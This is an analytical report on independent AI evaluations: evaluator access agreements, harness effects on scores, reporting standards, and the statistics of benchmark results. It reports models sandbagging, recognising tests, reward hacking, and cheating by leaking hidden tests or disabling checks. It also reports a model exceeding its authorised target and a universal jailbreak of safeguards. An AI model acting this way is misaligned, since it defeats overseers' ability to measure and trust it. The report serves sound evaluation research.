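In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this with "employee-like access", and the company said assessors should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers signed a public letter listing minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

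In private negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Their main worry was that trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

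Anthropic announced on 15 October that it is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the third, which gives evaluators similar publication rights and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits.

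On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Under the published terms, "embedded" can mean very different things.

| Evaluator | Developer | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Employee-like access to internal systems | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
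| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff for four months | Two reports, subject to redactions and a rule on employees' remarks |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Selected models, tests and transcripts for six weeks | Editorial control, subject to redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has some useful protections. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its working conditions and their limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

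The rule on employees' remarks is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the public from rumours and misunderstandings. But evaluators learn most when an employee tells them about a problem that nobody has written down, and Apollo may be unable to publish that information without OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

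Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

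OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but even if it is right, employees who have heard the accusation may be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

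Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit, because Transluce has access to at least one such model and the public has no other way to test it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a warning, but the public would have to trust it to do so. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

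Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Calling Goodfire an independent assessor like the others would mislead readers.

Critics concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the access was nothing like an employee's and that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI's arrangement is weaker than Anthropic's, at least on paper, because Anthropic gave METR broader access and a clearer right to publish.

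The advance announcements may help readers as much as any clause in the agreements. Before starting, Apollo and Transluce publicly committed to reports, so people will notice if one never appears, whereas outsiders wouldn't know that a report on a confidential evaluation was missing. Transluce's staff begin work in early December 2026, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

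## Describing what was tested and how

An evaluator with full freedom to publish can still mislead readers by reporting a score as if it depended only on the model. The harness and elicitation also affect the result, so a score describes how the model performed in a particular set-up.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both came from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people.

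ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the different harnesses used in the two runs. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using what it has learned.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
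|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

The 62.7% score can be compared with other models' scores because ARC Prize gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The 99.9% score measures how well Astra plays these games with memory features that OpenAI designed for it.

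OpenAI gave only the 99.9% in the introduction to its launch announcement, as evidence that Astra had reached the test's ceiling. News coverage then compared it with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored in the Standard harness. The technology site TNW also printed this comparison, then acknowledged the problem in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold gain.

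OpenAI's complaint about the Standard harness was reasonable. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) described how the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long, so the model had to keep working out the game again. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

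An identical interface may therefore suit one company's model better than another's. But OpenAI's advice to compare models using the settings from its own products could favour its own models, unless rival models also get the settings that suit them. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them, which is a better solution.

The comparison with humans depends on the set-up too. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no code interpreter.

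### The fields a report needs

| Field | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact checkpoint (a saved stage of training) and how it differs from the released model |
| Reasoning setting | How much effort the model could spend on thinking |
| Safeguards | Which filters and monitors were on, and whether the model had refusal training |
| Tools | What the model could use, such as a web browser or code interpreter |
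| Harness | The prompts, memory and control code, with their version |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, time and money |
| Attempts | How many tries the model had, and how the evaluator combined them |
| Grading | Who or what scored the answers, and how anyone checked the scoring |
| Environment | What the model acted on, such as a simulated network, and whether anyone defended it |

The number of attempts is especially easy to misread. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports a 93.33% pass rate on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for hacking exercises. A scenario counted as a pass if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 10% chance of success per trial would pass such a scenario about 81% of the time, so a high pass rate doesn't mean the model is reliable.

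The same card includes results from the security company Irregular, which found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of its 11 long hacking challenges (64%), with an average success rate of 26%. A headline could use either percentage, but the first is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the second to one who gets a single chance.

If a report doesn't say whether safeguards were on during a test, readers can't tell whether the model behaved well or the safeguards blocked its bad behaviour. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported testing whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. OpenAI's sentence gives the safeguard condition for Sol but not for Astra. If Astra's safeguards were on, some of the improvement may have come from them.

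The version tested matters even when a developer is trying to be cautious. Anthropic ran its biology tests on several versions of Claude Opus 5, as it had for Mythos Preview, and reported the highest score on each test. That is sensible for estimating how dangerous the model might be, but no single version may have achieved all of those scores.

A wrong entry can be worse than a missing one. Anthropic first reported a limit of one million tokens for one test in its Claude Opus 4.8 card, then corrected this six days later to say there was no limit. Until then, readers would have thought the model had achieved its result under a one-million-token limit.

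### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends most of these fields. It also recommends that evaluators state which claim they designed the test to support, because different claims need different harnesses.

| Claim | Suitable harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| *Strong elicitation:* the model can do this kind of task | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have | Harness, tools, elicitation advice, budget, cost, and why the set-up fits the claim |
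| *Controlled comparison:* one model outperforms another | A shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
| *Safeguard robustness:* the safeguards withstand this kind of attack | A set-up for the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary | Safeguard configuration, behaviour tested, attack method, harness and budget |

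When an evaluation is meant to elicit a model's best performance, a weak harness causes measurement error. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, so an evaluator who left out compaction would have underestimated the model.

In a controlled comparison, consistency matters more than the highest possible score. OpenAI cites as an example METR's work on time horizons, which estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. METR uses shared tasks and scoring, and a small set of harnesses. When it expanded the tasks and moved to new software, it reported the change and retested models.

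The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards, a single attack pattern that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. Finding it took six hours of expert work. The Institute used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that preserved the pattern from one turn to the next. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the Institute could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. The finding therefore applies to the earlier configuration, and if a report left that out, readers might apply the finding to the released product.

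The guidance comes from OpenAI, whose models the evaluators are testing, but its central distinction has support elsewhere. *Best Practice*, written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends always grading outputs the same way. Whether to keep prompts and settings the same depends on the evaluator's goal, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. It also recommends that evaluators document each change they make to a test and how it affected the results. *Best Practice* mainly covers automatically graded questions, so it doesn't support OpenAI's advice on agents or safeguards.

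OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models through Codex as a baseline, which it calls a "common floor". This is reasonable for OpenAI's own models, since many customers use them that way and evaluators can still try something stronger. The request can also work against OpenAI's interests, because OpenAI may have to add safeguards if a model scores higher on a dangerous task.

Codex is less convincing as a neutral harness for comparing different companies' models, a use OpenAI also suggests. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, as they do in Codex, and a rival's model may not have been trained with either. Running every model in several harnesses and publishing all the results would reduce OpenAI's advantage.

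OpenAI also warns, correctly, that giving simulated attackers too large a budget can exaggerate a risk. But nobody knows exactly what real attackers will spend, and a developer benefits from a low estimate. So the evaluator should choose the budget and, where possible, report results at several budget levels.

OpenAI says in a footnote to the guidance that it doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, or how they should test what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do.

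### When a score is only a lower bound

In one set of cyber range tests, the UK AI Security Institute raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. According to OpenAI, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget.

The result at 100 million tokens is therefore a lower bound. If a model completes 16 steps of an attack with that budget, it might complete more with a larger one, which the evaluator didn't test. If the last few increases in budget had made no difference, the evaluator could say that the model had probably reached its limit in that harness, though a better harness might still take it further.

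"Up to 59%" refers to the largest improvement, not a typical one, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the figure is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points.

The Institute saw the same pattern with GPT-5.5, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. The Institute estimated that an expert would need 20 hours. An attacker can try repeatedly, so even a one-in-ten success rate may be a concern. OpenAI's guidance recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is roughly the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. Here, each success costs about ten times as much as an attempt, which might still be cheap for a criminal group.

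However, this is a lower bound on what the model can do in that environment, and real networks may be harder to attack. The Institute noted that its ranges lacked many features of real networks, including defensive tools. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested the effect of defence by adding AI agents that protected the network. Attacking agents succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended ranges and 0–55% on defended ones. An evaluator could therefore say that GPT-5.5 can sometimes break through a small, poorly defended network, but couldn't treat its success rate there as a minimum for a well-defended company.

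### Checks on the result

A score can be misleading even when the report fully describes the set-up. Besides cheating, which affects how an evaluator should count successes, a report should cover five other problems.

**Refusals.** Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 32 of the other 40 right. Its score is 32% if refusals count as failures and 80% if they are excluded. SecureBio reports "refusal-corrected" scores for this reason. On two of its biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 beat an early version of GPT-5.5 after this correction, although they had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. The correction can introduce bias, because the questions a model answers may be easier than the rest. A report should give both scores and the number of refusals.

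**Contamination.** A model that hasn't seen the answers in training may still be able to find them online. Developers can also misreport what was in the training data. Anthropic first reported that the only ARC-AGI-1 questions in Claude Opus 4.5's training data were the public training questions from that earlier ARC Prize test. It later disclosed that the data had also included the public test questions, and replaced a chart of scores on those questions with one showing scores on a set it had not trained on. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

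**Broken tasks.** Missing files, wrong answer keys and unreliable tools can make a task impossible, while a flawed grader can make it too easy. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's ability to act on its own, some attempts passed the automatic grader without completing the task. In one, the model started a web server but didn't connect it to a real AI model as instructed. OpenAI found the problem only by reading the attempts. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in a web-hacking test because of infrastructure problems, which at least lets readers see that the score doesn't cover the full test.

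**Evaluation awareness and sandbagging.** A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. It may also *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, to avoid the consequences of a high score. Evaluation awareness and sandbagging need separate checks, because a model can recognise a test and still do its best.

Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 tasks in which high scores appeared likely to lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. On the main test, the model had an incentive to score below 50%, but it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. It scored 100% on two other sets of questions. By contrast, *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5, an earlier model, sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities.

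Apollo also read GPT-5.5's written reasoning. In 52% of the samples where the model had a reason to sandbag, it showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test. Without that incentive, the figure was 0%. In some samples, the model identified the exercise as a test of sandbagging or deception.

The correct answers are good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag in this test, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it believed the threat was real. The other 48% of samples are somewhat reassuring, because even if they included every wrong answer, the model got more than 99% of them right. But it may have recognised the test in some of those samples without writing that down.

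A lower rate of visible test awareness isn't necessarily good news. Forkast reported that when the rate fell for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo warned that the model might be less aware of the test, or its awareness might be harder to see. METR, which also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

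A model's awareness that it is being tested can sometimes prevent an evaluator from reaching a conclusion. According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo cited this as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. A report should state how often the model showed awareness, how the evaluator looked for it, and whether the evaluator could read the model's reasoning.

### From a result to a risk label

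Developers often turn their results into a label such as "medium risk". A report should show how the results led to the label, since the label may determine which safeguards a model gets and is often the only part people remember.

In the 2024 GPT-4o system card, for example, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness separately for text and voice, using thresholds it had set in advance. The text study, which covered political topics, compared articles and chatbots generated by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of the twelve cases. OpenAI concluded that text had "marginally crossed into medium risk".

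In the voice study, which surveyed more than 3,800 people, AI audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones, and AI conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. OpenAI rated voice as low risk. GPT-4o still got an overall rating of medium because of a borderline result for text, since OpenAI's rules set a model's overall rating by its highest category. Every other category was low.

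OpenAI disclosed the rule for combining categories and admitted that the result was marginal. But it didn't state the persuasion threshold alongside the results, so readers can't tell why three cases out of twelve were enough to cross it, or whether two would have been. Samadi argues in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (2026) that a label like "medium" spreads more easily than the qualification "marginally". OpenAI's current framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and no longer includes persuasion.

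OpenAI explained its cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.5 much better. It treated the model as "High" but below "Critical", a level that includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. To test whether the model reached "Critical", OpenAI gave it a large computing budget and had it attack widely used, well-protected software. The model found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack. Readers can see what kind of result would have counted towards a higher rating and consider whether a larger budget or a better harness might have produced it.

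The section on AI self-improvement in the same card is worse. OpenAI states there that GPT-5.4 Thinking did not reach the "High" threshold and that the results rule out its doing so, but the card is for GPT-5.5. The text is probably left over from the previous card, but the stated conclusion is still about the wrong model.

Anthropic explained more of its reasoning for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, which makes the weak points in that reasoning easier to find. It defines its higher biological threshold, CB-2, as the ability to replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. It also sets markers of "notable capability" for individual tests. Opus 5 passed the first marker on an RNA design task by beating the 75th percentile of human participants. It also passed the marker on a test of predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble.

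Anthropic nevertheless placed the model below CB-2. It describes these markers as necessary but not sufficient signs of danger, so passing them doesn't contradict its conclusion. But it relied heavily on evidence that another model, Claude Mythos 5, was stronger. In a small experiment, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

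Three runs are very little evidence for a judgement about weapons, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had not repeated the experiment at scale. The model may also have failed because of poor elicitation. A well-resourced team, which is what the threshold is about, could tell the model to stop checking and get on with the design. Anthropic may still be right about Opus 5, but this experiment doesn't show what the model could do with competent supervision.

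Thresholds can also change between reports. In his review of an earlier card, *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had changed the CB-2 threshold from significantly helping people who want to build novel weapons to replacing world-leading specialists. The new threshold is harder to reach. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. A report should print the old and new wording together, so that readers can tell whether a model stayed below the threshold because of its abilities or because the threshold changed.

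A risk label can change without a new test score. In September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

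## Presenting scores and their uncertainty

If a model answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly, a reported score of 83% may describe only its performance on those questions. More often, the evaluator wants readers to conclude that the model would get about 83% of similar questions right, but 100 questions are much weaker evidence for this broader claim.

### What a percentage measures

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, gave the two claims separate names. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider population of similar questions that could have been in the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

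The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are usually about the same number, but their uncertainty differs. If a model always gets the same 83 questions right and the other 17 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83%, and running the test again gives no new information. But another set of 100 questions might have contained 12 that it can't answer, or 22, so its generalized accuracy remains uncertain. If a model instead has an 83% chance of getting each question right, its score will vary from run to run, and repeating the test will reduce the uncertainty about both kinds of accuracy.

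The *standard error* of a score is the typical size of the error that chance introduces. For n questions with k runs of each, its square is:

- **Benchmark accuracy:** W / nk
- **Generalized accuracy:** B / n + W / nk

W is how much results vary between runs of the same question, and B is how much the model's success rate varies from one question to another. Extra runs of the same questions shrink only the W / nk term. An evaluator who ran the same 100 questions 50 times would know the benchmark accuracy very precisely, but might know little more about the generalized accuracy than after a few runs.

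Evaluators often publish a margin of error without saying whether it applies to benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues compared ways of calculating the margin, using simulated data and the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, this gives valid margins for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully claim that its model beat a rival's on the test without good evidence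 that it is better at the subject.

The researchers also tried a *generalized linear mixed model*, a statistical method that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses them to predict the chance of a correct answer. It produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower margins, but required more assumptions about the data. It also showed that the difficulty labels supplied by GPQA-Diamond's question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. Different things may be hard for people and models, or the labels may be wrong. Either way, a claim that a model can answer "expert-level" questions may depend heavily on the opinion of whoever labelled them.

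A margin of error does not account for a poor choice of questions. Reporting generalized accuracy means treating the test as a random sample from a larger population of questions, but test writers don't choose questions at random. For example, they may prefer questions that are easy to grade, and a model may do worse on the ones they left out.

### The margin around one score

The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. The Institute doesn't name its formula, but the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the same figures:

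(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score (0.83), n is the number of questions (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 81.8%, plus or minus 7.3 points. Its centre is slightly below 83% because the formula shifts scores towards 50%, by more when there are fewer questions.

A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 76% to 90%, which is close enough here. But it fails when a score is 0% or 100%, and 0% is often the best possible result in safety testing. If a model does nothing dangerous in 100 trials, the formula gives a margin of zero, as though the model would never do anything dangerous. The Wilson interval runs from zero to 3.7%, or from zero to about 0.4% after 1,000 trials without an incident.

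A 95% interval should contain the model's underlying accuracy about 95% of the time. If someone repeated the evaluation with different but similar questions, the new score would have its own sampling error and would fall outside the original interval roughly one time in six. ISED is therefore slightly too optimistic when it describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from such a repeat.

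### Comparing two models on the same questions

The Canadian post also compares scores of 83 and 87 out of 100, and says that because their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one model is better. But overlap is a poor test when both models answered the same questions.

Suppose models A and B take a test of 1,000 questions. A gets 830 right and B gets 850.

| | B right | B wrong |
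|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 820 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 140 |

The two models' separate 95% intervals, about 81–85% and 83–87%, overlap. If the models had answered different questions, the standard error of the 2-point difference would be about 1.6 points, and B's lead could easily be luck.

But they answered the same questions and had the same result on 960 of them. Only the other 40 separate them, and B won 30 of those. If b is the number that only B got right and a is the number that only A got right, the standard error of the difference is:

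√(a + b − (b − a)²/n) / n = √(10 + 30 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0063

That is about 0.63 percentage points, so the 95% interval for B's lead is roughly 0.8 to 3.2 points. B is probably slightly better at this kind of question.

The Canadian conclusion still holds for scores of 83 and 87. The evidence for the higher-scoring model would be strongest if it correctly answered every question the other model did, plus four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same model one time in eight, which is too often to rule out luck.

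A reader can't do the paired calculation from two published percentages. The evaluator needs to publish the results for each question or, if the questions are secret, at least the number of questions that each model got right and the other got wrong.

### One try, any try or every try

When a model can attempt a task more than once, "success rate" can mean very different things. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers point out that a 70% success rate doesn't make an agent reliable, because any single attempt may still fail. For five independent tries, the figures are:

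| Measure | Formula | Result for p = 70%, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one try | p | 70% |
| Success in at least one of k tries, or pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | 99.8% |
| Success in every one of k tries, or pass^k | pᵏ | 16.8% |

The probability of succeeding at least once in several tries is a suitable measure for a claim about misuse if the attacker can easily retry and recognise a success. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to reveal a dangerous recipe can rephrase the request hundreds of times. If a safeguard blocks each attempt with 99% probability, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 attempts gets through about 63% of the time. The probability of succeeding on a single try is more relevant if a failed attempt would alert the victim or use up scarce materials.

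The share of tasks an agent completes in every try is a suitable score for a claim about reliability. For example, a company that lets an agent issue refunds without supervision needs it to work each time. The Princeton researchers suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to replace one. They studied 14 models, with five runs per task, and found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They call the findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks.

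These formulas work for one task at a time and can give badly wrong answers when applied to an average over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose the model succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, so its overall success rate was 50%. Putting 50% into the formulas would suggest that it succeeds at least once in five tries on 97% of tasks, and every time on 3%. The correct averages are about 66% and 34%, because retrying doesn't help with tasks the model can't do and hardly matters for tasks it can always do.

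An evaluator should therefore calculate the measure for each task and then average the results across tasks. METR runs each task six times. If a model succeeds in four runs, there are 15 possible pairs of runs. Fourteen of these pairs contain at least one success and six contain two, so the model has an estimated 93% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries and a 40% chance of succeeding both times.

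Two tests with the same average score can also differ in how consistent the results are on each question. In the NIST study, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Results on any given question were more consistent in the table task, but they varied more from one question to another. Consistent failures are easier to manage because users can learn which questions to avoid.

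### How scoring rules change a headline

METR's time horizon shows how much a result can depend on what counts as a success. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much faster.

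OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators gives an example in which GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about six. Human reviewers had found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and the lower estimate excludes them. OpenAI recommends that evaluators disclose which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

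GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

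| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard practice, can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

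A confidence interval accounts for chance under one rule but not for the possibility that the rule is wrong, so someone who saw only "11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40" would underestimate the uncertainty. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

METR acknowledges that the wording of a task can affect the cheating rate too. METR (2026) also updated the tests in January, raising the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and changing or removing some that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The update shifted the time horizon estimates for existing models, so anyone quoting a time horizon should give the version of the test.

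In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, described using an AI tool to search transcripts of the Center's past evaluations for cheating. They distinguished *solution contamination*, in which a model finds information that gives away the answer, from *grader gaming*, in which it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Logs with a success due to cheating |
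|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming problems) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the code would pass | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | At least 4.8% |

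Most of these rates are too low to change a headline score much, but they are minimums, because the search may have missed some kinds of cheating. They are also percentages of all logs, including failed attempts. If models had succeeded in 20% of the CVE-Bench logs, a rate of 4.8% would mean that about a quarter of the successes were false. The rates also come from older models and, judging by GPT-5.6 Sol's results, may not apply to newer ones.

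Whether an action counts as cheating can depend on the claim being tested. Crashing a server shows nothing about a model's skill at exploiting a particular flaw, but someone worried about disruption might count it as a success. Hamin and Edelman recommend clear rules in the task instructions, which also make it easier to compare evaluators' results.

### One headline number or several

A single number spreads much further than a table. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors have become obsessed with the time-horizon chart, and AI companies have fought to outdo one another's scores on it. A list of results would probably not have spread as far, and each company could have advertised whichever result made it look best.

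But readers tend to miss the uncertainty. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the previous leader's, which reinforced the impression that progress was speeding up. The interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, but readers of METR's web page had to hover over a dot on the chart to see it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein had already warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

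Journalists also round numbers. METR estimated in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quoted all of this accurately under the words "Pace of progress has doubled". The phrase summarizes the estimate fairly, but a reader who remembers only that won't know the true increase could plausibly be as low as 50% or as high as 180%.

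The choice of a 50% success rate for METR's time horizons is itself a scoring rule. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the horizons are much shorter at 80%, although they have grown at a similar rate. METR publishes both, but not a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The best-known horizon uses 50% partly because higher success rates are harder to measure, but few employers would accept that level of reliability.

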